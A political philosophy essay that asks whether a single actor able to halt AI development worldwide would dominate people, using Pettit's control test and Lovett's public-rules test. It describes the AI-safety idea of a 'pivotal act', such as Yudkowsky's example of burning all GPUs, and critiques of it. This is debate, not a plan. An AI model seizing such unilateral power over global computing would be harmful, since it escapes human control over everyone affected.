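# Control or public rules: two tests of arbitrary power, applied to an actor that alone could stop AI development

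## Domination and the actor that alone can stop AI

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is the theory that people are free when they have no master. It is unrelated to the American Republican Party. The idea goes back to the Roman republic, where the opposite of a free person was a slave, who lived at the will of a *dominus*, or master. English and American writers took it up in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have led its modern revival.

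Republican theorists have applied their theory of domination to slavery, marriage, workplaces, colonial rule and, more recently, technology. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the companies behind social media algorithms have the power of a master over their users, who cannot hold them to account. A body that alone could stop the development of artificial intelligence anywhere in the world would be a more extreme case. It would hold power over a great many people, some of whom would badly want it to use that power. Could such a body stop being a master by publishing rules and binding itself to them?

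### Interference, and power that nobody uses

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes a choice as a set of options that are all open to the chooser. Another agent interferes by deliberately removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to the chooser, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Accidents do not count, as in Hamilton's example of a passenger who unknowingly takes another commuter's favourite seat. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, want a narrower definition on which only removing an option counts as interference, so a threatened fine would not.

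Domination is exposure to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not that agent uses it. The standard example is a kindly slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone, although the law would let him start whipping them tomorrow. Isaiah Berlin's influential account of "negative" liberty counts people as free to the extent that others do not interfere with them, so it implies that these slaves have a fair amount of freedom, and more than a cruel owner's slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds the example of a slave who learns over the years to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. His life improves, but it seems odd to say that he is becoming free. Republicans conclude that the unfreedom lies in the relationship, because laws and customs let the master do as he likes, however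 he actually treats his slaves.

Pettit acknowledges that slavery is a hard case to reason from, because so much is wrong with it at once. Milder cases isolate the point better. In one of his examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker speaks freely only with the employer's permission. Joseph Priestley made a similar complaint about the American colonies in 1769. England taxed them lightly, but he argued that the power that could take one penny from them could take their last. Unused power also shapes conduct, since a slave who expects his master to step in will adjust his behaviour in advance, and the master then controls him without acting. Hamilton quotes Pettit's image that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door".

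Critics have long objected that talk of domination is a roundabout way of talking about security against interference. Suppose two women face the same small chance of interference, one because her master is mild and the other because the law restrains hers. If only the chance matters, they are equally free. Pettit replies that the power to interfere is a concern in addition to the chance of interference, and only the first woman lives under that power, however unlikely its use. The dispute is over whether the power matters apart from the chance, and further examples are unlikely to persuade someone who is unmoved by the case of the mild master. Those who are moved by it conclude that the remedy is to curb the master's power or the slave's dependence on him, and that improving his character does neither.

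Republicans can object to unused power without objecting to every power that someone might acquire. Enough people acting together could stop almost anyone from doing almost anything, so a theory that counted every group that might form would find domination everywhere. Pettit therefore distinguishes an existing agent that could interfere if it chose from the mere possibility that such an agent might form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry contrasts two cases. Students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all acted together, but none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. Wealthy diners who see a homeless man walk in can each count on the others to support throwing him out, so he is at their mercy.

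By the same reasoning, the world's governments do not dominate AI developers merely because the governments might one day agree to shut down every developer. Domination requires an agent that is organised well enough to act and knows what it can do. The agent can be a group. Pettit mentions a team of beach lifesavers, who would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

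### What "arbitrary" means

Republicans have traditionally called this kind of power arbitrary, a word that in ordinary speech means random or unreasonable. Randomness cannot be what makes the power objectionable, because a slave who can predict his master perfectly still has a master. To deal with unreasonableness, Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary *power* of interference from a power of arbitrary *interference*. In the first phrase, "arbitrary" is descriptive and means roughly "unchecked", and one can find out whether a power is unchecked without judging whether its uses are good. In the second, the word is a criticism of the interference itself. Pettit thinks that people who confuse the two wrongly conclude that republicans have built a moral judgement into their definition of freedom.

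Unchecked power and unreasonable interference can each occur without the other. An actor able to stop AI projects might stop only those that any informed person would want stopped, while nothing except its own judgement kept it from stopping the rest. A licensing board under close review by the courts might refuse a harmless project for a foolish reason. The first case is domination, even if the actor has a good record, because its power is unchecked.

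Republicans disagree about which check a power needs. Pettit holds that those subject to the power must control it. The political theorist Frank Lovett at first held that effective rules known to everyone concerned are enough. The disagreement hardly matters for a slave-owner, who meets neither standard, but it matters a great deal for a powerful body that writes down what it will do and reliably does it.

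### The pivotal act

The idea that one actor might halt AI development everywhere comes from AI safety, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named the decisive step a "pivotal act". The term spread from about 2020, according to a recollection in the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. Formally, it is an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but in most discussions it means a single decisive step by a small group that ends the danger from uncontrolled AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that such an act is necessary. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Because suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, he expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer. If the strongest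 developers held back, or built only a weak, safe system, they would just delay the danger, because someone else would build a strong one. He concluded that the first group with a powerful system that does what it is told must use it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. His stock example was burning all GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI. He said that he did not advocate this and meant it as a rough gauge of the power required. He also argued that no system weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could do it.

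Many researchers doubt that anyone needs to do this. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepted that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI, but he denied that one laboratory should therefore shut down the rest by force. A laboratory can show influential outsiders what its systems do and help them regulate, whereas a plan of sabotage would frighten its rivals into racing. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called the notion misguided because well-behaved AI could reduce the risk in many smaller ways. He added that the hard power needed to restrict the world's computers would let its holder dictate a new world order. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022),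 the need for a pivotal act was among the claims that eight members of the team most disagreed with. They thought that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a few actors must end it unilaterally. Eight people from one company are a small sample, though they work on the problem that Yudkowsky describes.

### The test case

Doubts about the pivotal act do not settle who would hold the power to stop AI. Critch imagined a network of devices, installed by many states and companies, that would disable computers running rogue AI. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, what would happen to countries that refused monitoring, and whether those in charge would stay friendly. Critch's route is less violent than one laboratory seizing control, but in either case someone must operate the system that can stop every project. *More than 1,200 AI workers across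 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for a single body with power over every project, but someone would still have to control any tools that worked worldwide.

Suppose that one actor can stop any AI project anywhere and that nobody else can. This "halting actor" may be a state, a coalition, a company or some other organised body, and how it gained this capacity does not matter for the test. It publishes the conditions under which it will act. For example, it might declare that it will stop any project that trains a model above a stated size before the model has passed a stated safety test.

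This actor has power over two groups. The first is everyone whose projects it can stop: companies, universities, governments, and individuals who build AI or might want to. Stopping a project removes an option, and a credible threat to stop it is also interference. How serious their complaint is depends partly on what else the actor can interfere with. Pettit distinguishes dominating a person from dominating only a choice. He reserves the first, more serious charge for power over basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating, gaining access to material resources and making contracts. Training a very large AI model isn't on any such list. But if Christiano is right about the hard power involved, an actor able to stop every such project could also interfere with much else.

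The second group consists of those who rely on the halting actor to stop others, which may be nearly everyone whom a dangerous AI would harm. Their exposure to the actor's power is less obvious, because if it lets a reckless project go ahead, the project does the harm, and it is not clear that standing by counts as interference. Yet an actor with no substitute can demand concessions in return for its protection. It can tell a country that it will let a dangerous project next door continue unless the country changes its trade policy, which is a threat to penalise a choice. Many people belong to both groups. For example, a laboratory may fear a halt to its own work and also count on the actor to halt a rival.

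A rule that the actor will stop projects *only* when the published conditions hold protects developers, but it lets the actor do nothing even when the conditions are met. People who rely on the actor to stop projects need a rule that it will act *whenever* the conditions hold, though that rule alone would let it stop other projects too. Protecting both groups requires both rules.

Published conditions can also have very different things behind them. Four arrangements cover the range, from a bare promise to shared control:

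1. Announced rules: the halting actor publishes rules and promises to keep them, but can change or break them. A coalition of states posts its conditions online, and its council can rewrite them the next morning.
2. Locked rules: the halting actor installs a mechanism that applies its rules and that it can no longer override. Software issues a shutdown order when a project meets the published conditions and at no other time, and the actor has destroyed the only keys that could alter the software.
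3. Enforced rules: an outside body can punish or disable the halting actor for a breach and must agree to any change, but the people affected do not control that body. A tribunal whose judges choose their own successors can cut the power to the shutdown system, though it cannot stop an AI project itself.
4. Controlled rules: these work like enforced rules, except that the people affected share equally in control over the rules and the enforcer. Developers and those who rely on the actor elect the tribunal, each with one vote, and vote in the same way on every change to the rules.

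The test concerns only domination, not whether the world would be better off with a halting actor. Republican theorists distinguish freedom from well-being, and someone could judge that the actor dominates people and still accept it to avoid a catastrophe. Under which of the four arrangements, if any, would the actor no longer dominate those whose projects it can stop? Under which, if any, would it no longer dominate those who rely on it to stop others?

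## Pettit's view: power is non-arbitrary only if those subject to it control it

Pettit's answer to those questions depends on who controls the halting actor, though he did not always put it that way. In *Republicanism* (1997), interference was non-arbitrary when it tracked the interests of the people subject to it. According to the *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), these had to be shared interests, as identified by people's own judgements. A ruler who closed the taverns to improve his subjects' health would be interfering arbitrarily if they did not see this as being in their interest. According to Arnold and Harris's summary of this early view in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), the ruler also had to be forced to serve his subjects' interests, and choosing to do so was not enough.

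By 2012 Pettit had moved from interests to control. *On the People's Terms* argues that a coercive state does not dominate its citizens insofar as they share equally in controlling it. Pettit also began to write "uncontrolled" where he had written "arbitrary", for two reasons. People often call an action arbitrary when it breaks established rules, which suggests that an action within the rules cannot be arbitrary, even if the rules work against those who live under them. The word also hints at moral condemnation, which he wanted to keep out of the definition. The first reason applies directly to the halting actor. An official who follows published conditions exactly does nothing arbitrary in the everyday sense, but Pettit wanted a term that would still allow us to say that the official's employer dominates people.

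Pettit's later test differs from his 1997 test in substance as well as wording. Suppose an outside court forces a ruler to serve people's shared interests, as the people themselves see them, but the people have no control over the court. On a natural reading, the ruler passes the 1997 test. He fails the later control test, under which power is non-arbitrary only if those subject to it share equally in controlling it, because the court could stop protecting the people tomorrow and they could do nothing about it. Enforced rules have the same weakness, because their tribunal appoints its own members.

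### The benevolent and the virtuous despot

A state forces its citizens to do things, so its power over them needs justification. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit first considers whether the benefits a state provides could justify that power. Republicans have long answered by imagining a benevolent despot, a monarch with unlimited power who gives his subjects a just and efficient system of law. The subjects can speak, trade and travel as they like, but the monarch chose to give them these liberties and could take them back at any time, from all of them or from just one. Pettit thinks these subjects are slaves with a good master. He quotes Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, who held that a man is a slave even if he serves "the best and gentlest man in the world".

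The American colonists made the same complaint about a benefit they had received. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they had protested against, and at the same time passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding on them. The claim enraged them even though the tax was gone. A halting actor that dropped an unpopular rule after complaints but kept the power to bring it back would be in Parliament's position.

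Pettit allows that people may have good reason to leave an illegitimate regime in place if overthrowing it would do too much harm. Disabling the only barrier to a catastrophe might do great harm, so on his view people may have reason to tolerate the halting actor for now, but this would not make its power legitimate.

The political theorist Daniel Bell has defended a "China model", under which officials earn their positions by proving both expertise and virtue. Pettit thinks that virtue, like benefits, does not make power non-arbitrary, though he accepts that it is better than mere benevolence. A despot who is benevolent only because he wants historians to be kind to him would change if he stopped caring about his reputation, while a virtuous despot would go on treating people well. But people with a virtuous ruler still depend on his will, which can fail permanently through corruption or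 on a single occasion through weakness. Pettit adds that power tends to destroy virtue, because it offers new opportunities for abuse and better ways of hiding it.

A halting actor staffed by conscientious safety researchers would therefore still dominate people. Others would have reason to expect good conduct, given the researchers' character, but no way to ensure it. Pettit concedes that his objection would lose its force against rulers who could not lose their virtue. He dismisses the idea of such human rulers as fantastical, though locked rules are an attempt to build something like them.

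### Equal shares in control

His own proposal starts from an everyday case. Suppose you spend too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. One Friday you ask for it back immediately, and he refuses. He has interfered with your choice, but he does not dominate you, because he is acting on terms that you set. If he kept the passport because he had decided that travel was bad for you, he would be imposing his own will, however kindly he meant it.

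Pettit admits that a state differs from the friend in several ways. Its citizens did not set it up, each is one among millions, and they will never agree unanimously on the terms it should follow. He replies that nobody can reasonably demand more than an equal share in setting those terms, because a larger share would be a form of power over everyone else. So he asks for a system of influence that is equally open to all and produces constraints everyone is ready to accept, even if some would have preferred different ones.

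*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a paper critical of Pettit, reports that for him people control a power when its holder can use it only on their terms, in a direction that they have the influence to determine. Influence alone is not control, since someone who jogs a driver's elbow influences where the car goes without steering it. The influence must also survive a change of mind by the power-holder. If a government held fair elections but could cancel them without fear of resistance, its citizens would vote only with its permission, and it would still be their master. Pettit therefore relies on a population that is disposed to resist, by voting and protest in ordinary times, by civil disobedience, and at the limit by revolution.

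The founders of a halting actor might prefer to appeal to consent. Governments could create it by treaty and then say that everyone had agreed to it. Pettit's answer is the Roman slave contract. A foreigner might sell himself into slavery in order to live in Rome, and he then had a master, however freely he had made the bargain. A world assembly could instead command the actor by majority vote and claim to express the will of humanity. Pettit objects to this as he does to Rousseau, who thought that a majority could, under the right conditions, express a people's general will. The losing minority does not share that will, so the state may still dominate its members even if it does not dominate the people as a whole.

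### The tough-luck test

Any workable system of control leaves officials some discretion, and Pettit offers a test for whether it leaves too much. Suppose the government decides to build a prison next to your house. You will be unhappy, but if the system of control is good enough, you will have reason to see the decision as just tough luck, like a natural accident. Otherwise, you will have reason to resent it as the act of a hostile or indifferent will.

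The test concerns what the system would have done without any hostility. The decision can pass even if an official who dislikes you voted for the prison, provided that the system, working properly, would have put it there anyway. You may also be wrong about the result, because the test is whether you have reason to see the decision as bad luck, not whether you actually do. You remain free to campaign against the prison.

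Pettit illustrates what the test adds with an imaginary committee that rules a country. It always decides by considerations that everyone regards as relevant, such as fairness and efficiency, and it never favours a faction. The people it rules can still object to its power, though not to its reasons, because nothing forces it to decide this way. He then imagines institutions, equally open to everyone, that make it harder and harder for the committee to decide on any other basis. Only with those institutions in place could people who lose out from a decision regard it as bad luck.

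A halting actor that publishes sensible rules and keeps them is in the position of the committee before the institutions are in place. If the actor shuts down a laboratory, the laboratory can check that its model exceeded the published size limit and had not passed the published safety test. But it cannot tell whether the actor chose that limit with this laboratory in mind, or whether the actor would have changed the rule overnight to spare a friend. Even if the laboratory has no evidence of hostility, it has no assurance that hostility would not have affected the decision.

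### The three powers

Pettit's 2026 paper distinguishes three powers a state might have over its citizens and asks how each could stop being arbitrary. The first, which Pettit calls corralling power, is the power to confine people within the state's jurisdiction. Discriminatory power is the power to treat like cases differently at will. Discretionary power, which a state could have even without the other two, is the power to choose at will which uniform laws everyone must live under.

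Pettit thinks the power to confine is fairly easy to deal with. Everyone has to live under some state because states have divided up the whole inhabited world, but that is the result of a long history and no existing state imposed it. A state can stop its citizens from leaving, but the people can prevent this by upholding a constitutional ban on it. Their own state has little influence over whether other countries will let them in.

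Rule-of-law constraints deal with discriminatory power. They require the state to make general, fairly stable laws and to ensure that its agencies interpret them consistently. People must be able to find out what the laws are, understand how they fit together and use them to guide their lives. These are the qualities people usually have in mind when they praise government by published rules.

But Pettit says that such constraints might be effective only if the constitution divides the state into centres of power that check one another, including, at the very least, independent courts, and the people as a whole uphold that division. A government that wrote the rules, judged cases under them and heard complaints about its own judgements could call any two cases different whenever it liked.

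A state could satisfy all these requirements and still have discretionary power. For example, a government might announce a nine o'clock curfew well in advance and apply it to everyone, ministers included, with independent courts enforcing it evenly. The curfew discriminates against nobody, but if the government could impose it whatever the people thought, they live at the government's discretion. Pettit therefore requires democracy as well as the rule of law. People need the power to select those who govern them, directly or through scrutiny of appointments, and the power to contest what the government does in the courts, in the media and in the streets.

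The order of Pettit's argument matters to anyone who hopes published rules will be enough. He values such rules but gives them only one function, and he thinks they need divided authorities and a watchful public to serve even that function.

### The same powers in the halting actor

The halting actor does not restrict movement, but nobody can escape its power by moving, because it reaches everywhere. People who want to escape an oppressive state can try to enter another. Pettit gives this option little weight, since other states may refuse them, and choosing among dominating states would still leave them dominated. Still, the option matters to those who manage to use it, and a researcher who has fallen out with the halting actor would not have it. Whether the actor's power is arbitrary would therefore depend entirely on how people could control it from inside its jurisdiction.

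Pettit's defense of states does not cover the actor either. He argues that a state does not dominate people merely by existing. The system of states grew out of countless separate actions, and no single agent maintains it or could abolish it. A state also has no acceptable alternative to remaining a state, because if it gave up its power, others would take over its people and territory. The actor, by contrast, is a single agent that maintains its own capacity to stop AI development and could give it up, however it acquired that capacity.

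The halting actor might answer that there is no acceptable alternative to it either, because without it someone would build a catastrophic AI. If Yudkowsky is right that nothing else can end the danger, this comes close to the argument for states. If Critch and Christiano are right that many actors could reduce the danger by smaller steps, the excuse fails. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the argument excuses only the actor's existence. Pettit's states still need popular control over how they use their power, although history made them unavoidable, and an unavoidable halting actor would need the same.

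An actor with discriminatory power could stop one company's training run and let an identical run continue at a company whose government it likes. Or it could protect one country from a reckless neighbour and leave another exposed to the same danger. A published rule that covers everyone, and commits the actor to halt whenever its conditions hold and only then, is the right kind of remedy. But under announced rules, the actor itself judges whether a model has passed the safety test, which leaves plenty of room for favouritism. Enforced rules add an independent judge, much as Pettit recommends, but the people have no part in upholding the judge's independence. If the tribunal and the actor colluded, nobody outside could do anything about it.

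Discretionary power remains even if the actor applies its rules with perfect consistency. Somebody decides how large a model may be before the rule covers it, which tests count, and how much they cost to pass. A low size limit would cover university departments, and a test that costs a billion dollars would exclude all but the richest companies, even though it applied to everyone equally. Under announced rules the actor makes these decisions alone. Under enforced rules the tribunal must also agree to any change, which protects people from sudden revisions but gives them no say. Locked rules prevent later changes, so everyone is bound by the choices of those who installed the mechanism. Only controlled rules give the people affected any control over these choices, so of the four arrangements only they could pass the control test.

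### Could all of humanity share control?

Nearly everyone alive is affected, but Pettit works out his institutions for countries. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he says that a free person is always free relative to some society. That society could in principle be the whole world, but he thinks it will be more local in practice because countries differ so much. He favours an international order in which no people is dominated by another or by a multinational body. Other republicans, including James Bohman and José Luis Martí, are more cosmopolitan.

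Each approach suggests a way of controlling a halting actor. Governments could share control on behalf of their peoples, which would build on existing institutions. But people who do not control their own government gain no control over the actor when that government votes. Giving each country one vote would also give people very unequal shares of control, with an Icelander's thousands of times larger than an Indian's. A worldwide electorate would avoid both problems, but no such electorate exists.

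The electorate would not have to vote on every technical threshold, because Pettit distinguishes several forms of popular control, including the selection of officials. He wants people to elect those with general authority, such as legislators. He would rather have officials with a narrow brief, such as judges, auditors and statisticians, appointed under rules of transparency and accountability, because elections would tempt them to please particular supporters. The experts who test AI models would presumably be appointed too, and people could control them by electing those who appoint and review them.

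A second form of control is contestation. A laboratory the actor had closed, or a town near a project it had left running, could challenge the decision, and any group could challenge the rule behind it. This requires information, independent media and courts willing to hear the case. But the actor may need to intervene within hours, and it may have to keep some of its methods secret so that rogue developers cannot evade them. Reviewing decisions afterwards would help when the actor has to move quickly. Secrecy is a harder problem, because people cannot contest decisions they do not know about.

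Pettit's remaining form of control limits what officials can do in the first place. It includes entrenched rights, checks and balances, the rule of law, and what he calls the rule of common reasons, under which officials must justify each measure by considerations that all sides accept as relevant. Countries develop such considerations through long public argument. Humanity as a whole has argued less about this, though most people would presumably accept that avoiding a catastrophe is relevant and that the actor must not favour one nation's industry.

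Simpson doubts that someone with a tiny share of influence over a collective decision controls it at all, and he says that making the shares equal does not obviously help. The difficulty grows with numbers, and in a worldwide electorate each share would be one part in several billion. Pettit's reply is in effect the tough-luck test, which depends on whether the system as a whole gives you reason to think that the result owed nothing to ill will, rather than on whether your vote could have changed it. That makes equal control among billions conceivable, but people would then need good grounds for trusting the system, because their own votes would give them almost no influence over it.

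Pettit doesn't claim that anyone can fully meet the standard. Existing democracies have many of the institutions he describes, but rarely as a coherent package. He treats control as an ideal to aim for and legitimacy as a matter of degree. An actor that could halt AI development would dominate people less under some popular control than under none.

### Is building AI a basic liberty?

All of this may seem out of proportion to the liberty at stake, since Pettit reserves the serious charge of dominating a person for power over basic liberties. In his 2024 chapter, he says that everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time and still benefit from it when others do. A liberty to take whatever you want fails the first condition, and a liberty to address an audience whenever you like fails the second, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everybody else was speaking too.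 A society needs to list only the most general, "upstream" liberties. The liberty to communicate your thoughts belongs on the list, and the liberty to convey a particular message follows from it, as long as the message is compatible with other people's basic liberties.

Building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, meets these standards poorly. Few organisations can afford it, and if the fears that motivate a halt are justified, one developer's use of the liberty could end everyone else's. A company also has no complaint of its own, because Pettit assumes that the domination of a group matters only through its effect on individuals. So the actor that can halt development might have unchecked power only over a few unusual choices by a few wealthy developers.

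But an actor that can stop AI development everywhere must be able to do much more. It has to know what computers around the world are doing and be able to switch them off. Since knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, it may also have to stop researchers from publishing them or passing them on. A network that can disable any computer running a rogue AI can probably disable the computers of a newspaper or a bank. Pettit says basic liberties vary with a society's technology, and in much of the world people now communicate, do research and manage their affairs by computer.

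How far this reply succeeds depends on how the actor's tools are built. If its only tool were a device inside AI chips that could only interrupt very large training runs, its power would reach little beyond frontier AI, and the objection would mostly stand. If it could shut down computers in general, or send inspectors into any building, the objection would fail. A published promise to use a general power only against large training runs does not make that power narrow, because the actor could still use it in other ways.

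The objection also doesn't address people who rely on the actor to stop others. In return for protecting a country, the actor could demand concessions on what the country's newspapers print or how its people worship, and these are basic liberties on any list.

### Would a people that strong be a master itself?

Simpson's main objection is that Pettit's remedy for domination recreates it. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him, though none can do so alone. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kindly. Either kindly master could bring about an attack by changing his mind, so the slave is at their mercy. In another version, all three are kindly. Two of them would then have to change their minds, but the slave still has reason to stay on their good side, and Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree.

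He gives the realistic parallel of a Dalit man, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Dalits have been lynched for this within living memory. Suppose the villagers have since sincerely rejected caste, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and Pettit himself insists that a change of heart among the powerful frees no one without an external check.

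Simpson argues that Pettit cannot deny that an unorganised crowd has any power to attack, because Pettit needs an unorganised people to have the power to restrain the state, and no individual can carry out a revolution alone. If the people have that power, they can also crush any one person, so they dominate everybody. If they lack it, the state dominates everybody. Either way, nobody can be free in the republican sense.

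The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real evil is ranking as another person's inferior, makes the same charge. He adds that the people would not need to act, since they could stop checking the state and let it attack the victim.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of group. A local council can adopt a goal such as public safety and make new plans as situations arise. The lifesavers it hires for the beach are a team with a few ready plans, such as one for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. Pettit sees the people of a democracy as a team of this second kind. Elections, protests and legal challenges are their plans for restraining a government, and each person can play a part because everyone expects the others to do the same. They have no such plan for picking on a particular citizen, just as the rules of the road let drivers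 avoid collisions together but give them no means of joining together to attack cyclists. Pettit answers Kolodny in the same way, arguing that a plan for checking the state does not imply a plan for ceasing to check it.

Whether this works depends on which plans people have ready. While caste norms persist, the villagers at the well have a ready plan for punishing a Dalit, so on Pettit's account they dominate him. Once the norms have disappeared, they no longer have that plan, and Pettit can say that the man is free. Simpson would reply that the villagers could revive it. Pettit would call that a danger of future domination, to be taken as seriously as it is likely. He says the same about a people that used its democratic habits to go outside the constitution, as Americans did in replacing theirs in 1787, and then turned on a minority. They disagree about how close a group must be to acting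 together before it counts as having power over someone. Pettit's answer seems more workable, since on Simpson's, anyone living near other people would be dominated.

The reply limits the form that controlled rules can take. If the people affected vote on every change to the halting actor's rules, their powers are closer to the council's than to the lifesavers'. A majority could adopt a size limit that happened to catch only the laboratories of one small country. Pettit's 2024 chapter suggests a safeguard. In it, the people may amend the framework of government, perhaps by a referendum that needs more than a simple majority, but only in ways that do not give one group power over another. The people's control over the enforcer needs similar limits. A standing right to suspend the tribunal by ballot would give them a plan for lifting the check, and Pettit's answer to Kolodny depends on their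 not having one.

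## Lovett's first view: effective public rules are enough

Under Pettit's test, a halting actor would have to share control with nearly everyone alive. Frank Lovett's early view sets a much lower bar, because on this view people can escape domination without having any say over the power they live under. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett held that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. The more they would lose by leaving, the more they depend on it. A worker who could easily find an equally good job depends little on her employer. At this stage Lovett also required one side to have more power than the other. A halting actor meets the conditions of dependence and unequal power, since nobody can move out of its reach or match its capacity. Whether it dominates people therefore depends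 on whether its power is arbitrary.

### The test, term by term

Lovett's definition, which Christopher McCammon quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Domination*, holds that power is arbitrary unless it is "reliably constrained" by rules, procedures or goals that are effective and common knowledge among everyone concerned. In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), Lovett defended this "procedural" definition against Pettit's "substantive" one. To apply a substantive definition, one has to find out whether the power follows the interests or the will of the people under it, while Lovett's requires finding out only whether known constraints govern its use.

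Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A secret code would fail this condition even if officials always followed it. So would a code that only AI developers had seen, because the rules also concern the people who rely on the halting actor to stop those developers. This matters in practice because a laboratory that wants to raise money for a large training run needs its investors to know the actor's rules and to know that the laboratory intends to follow them.

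Rules are effective when they actually govern what happens. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, reports that Lovett required someone to administer them impartially, and compares this to oversight by a third party. An impartial body uses its power to check interference on behalf of the people who might suffer it, but holds that power in its own right, not as their deputy. Pettit, by contrast, wants the people themselves to uphold the independence of the courts.

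In the *Republicanism* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett explains that to restrain power "reliably," a constraint must hold across a wide range of changes in circumstances. A slave who can predict his master's moods lacks this protection, because he would have nothing to rely on if his master changed. For the same reason, Lovett denied that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all, which is a problem for an actor that hopes to bind itself.

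Goals and procedures, like rules, can constrain officials, so officials can keep some discretion. Lovett's example is the US Federal Reserve, to which Congress has delegated wide discretion. He thinks this takes away nobody's freedom so long as the bank is answerable to a shared understanding of the goals it serves and the means it may use. Similarly, an actor with the power to halt AI development would not have to follow a formula for every decision. It could have the published goal of preventing AI catastrophes with as little disruption as possible, provided that someone could hold it to that goal. A vaguer goal would constrain the actor less, because outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a halt had served the goal. If they could never tell, the actor could use the goal to justify almost anything.

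The word "constrained" also excludes some public rules that everyone follows, such as "The king may do as he pleases", because a constraint has to rule out something the king could otherwise do. Power is arbitrary in degrees, so rules that exclude more make it less arbitrary. The definition sets no conditions on who wrote the rules or whom they favour.

### What it means for a law to rule

The philosopher Christian List offers a formal way to think about reliable constraint in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2006). He starts from the difference between a prescription and a fact. A law against theft is a prescription, which picks out the possible worlds without theft as permissible. If P is the statement that nobody steals, List writes the prescription as OP, meaning that P is true in every permissible world. OP can be true even if people steal. List therefore also considers which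 worlds are socially possible, meaning that they could come about given the institutions in place, and writes □P when P is true in all of them.

On this account, a law "rules" when □P holds as well as OP. Suppose there is a lot of theft on a street, and the authorities begin regular police patrols that catch every thief at once. The law has not changed, but theft is no longer possible under the new conditions. The facts now robustly match what the law prescribes. List compares such laws with the laws of nature, which also hold across many possible worlds, though legislators cannot change those.

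Let P be the statement that the halting actor stops a project only when its published conditions hold. Publishing the conditions establishes OP. A conscientious staff makes P true in the actual world for as long as it stays conscientious. Only institutions that would keep P true under a hostile staff could establish □P.

List uses the same framework to distinguish two ways of being free. A person's capability set contains the options open to her in a given world, and her rights set contains those open to her in all the relevant possible worlds. He imagines a generous dictator whose subjects have many resources and choices, and a poor republic whose citizens have few, though the constitution secures them. The dictator's subjects have large capability sets but empty rights sets, while the citizens have small capability sets whose options are all in their rights sets too. A halting actor that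 let nearly every project go ahead as a favour would put AI developers in the position of the dictator's subjects. One that had to follow a strict size limit would leave them fewer options but make those options secure. List thinks republicans will tend to prefer secure options to a wider range of options when they have to choose.

No institution could hold up in every imaginable world, since police officers can go on strike and courts can collapse. List considers whether it is enough for the worlds where institutions fail to be improbable. He doubts that republicans could accept this, since a mild master is also unlikely to turn nasty. Republicans want a guarantee, or at least a high probability, that a person will keep her options if the master does turn nasty. Lovett's "reliably" can usefully be read the same way. To test whether rules constrain a halting actor, we suppose that the actor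 wants to break them and ask what would happen.

List explicitly sets aside the question of what makes interference arbitrary, although Blunt reads him, like Lovett, as equating non-arbitrary power with rule by impartial law. List explains how a rule can be secure but leaves open whether a secure rule is enough for freedom.

### Why Lovett left out control

Lovett's main example in support of the view that effective public rules are enough is a society in which one group has gained far more power than the others. It uses this power directly, without constraint and for its own benefit. The weaker groups cannot challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its own rights and privileges and have independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees because it expects to lose little under rules designed for its benefit.

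Before the reform, a member of the powerful group could demand whatever he liked of the weaker groups. Afterwards he can demand only what is on the list, so the weaker groups are better off, even though they control nothing that they did not control before. Lovett takes this to show that rules can reduce domination even when they do not express the will of the people under them.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the countries that make the most advanced chips form a coalition that can stop any project in the world. They stop foreign projects when it suits them and leave their own alone. The other countries cannot resist, so they ask the coalition to publish its exemptions and let independent judges make sure it follows them. If the coalition agreed, foreign laboratories would still face limits from which its own laboratories were exempt, but they could plan their work according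 to the rules without courting the coalition's officials.

Pettit could accept much of this. In his terms, the powerful lose their discriminatory power but keep their discretionary power over what the rules are. The example is good evidence that rules reduce domination, but it does not show that rules alone can end it, because the weaker groups might have escaped one kind of domination and still live under another.

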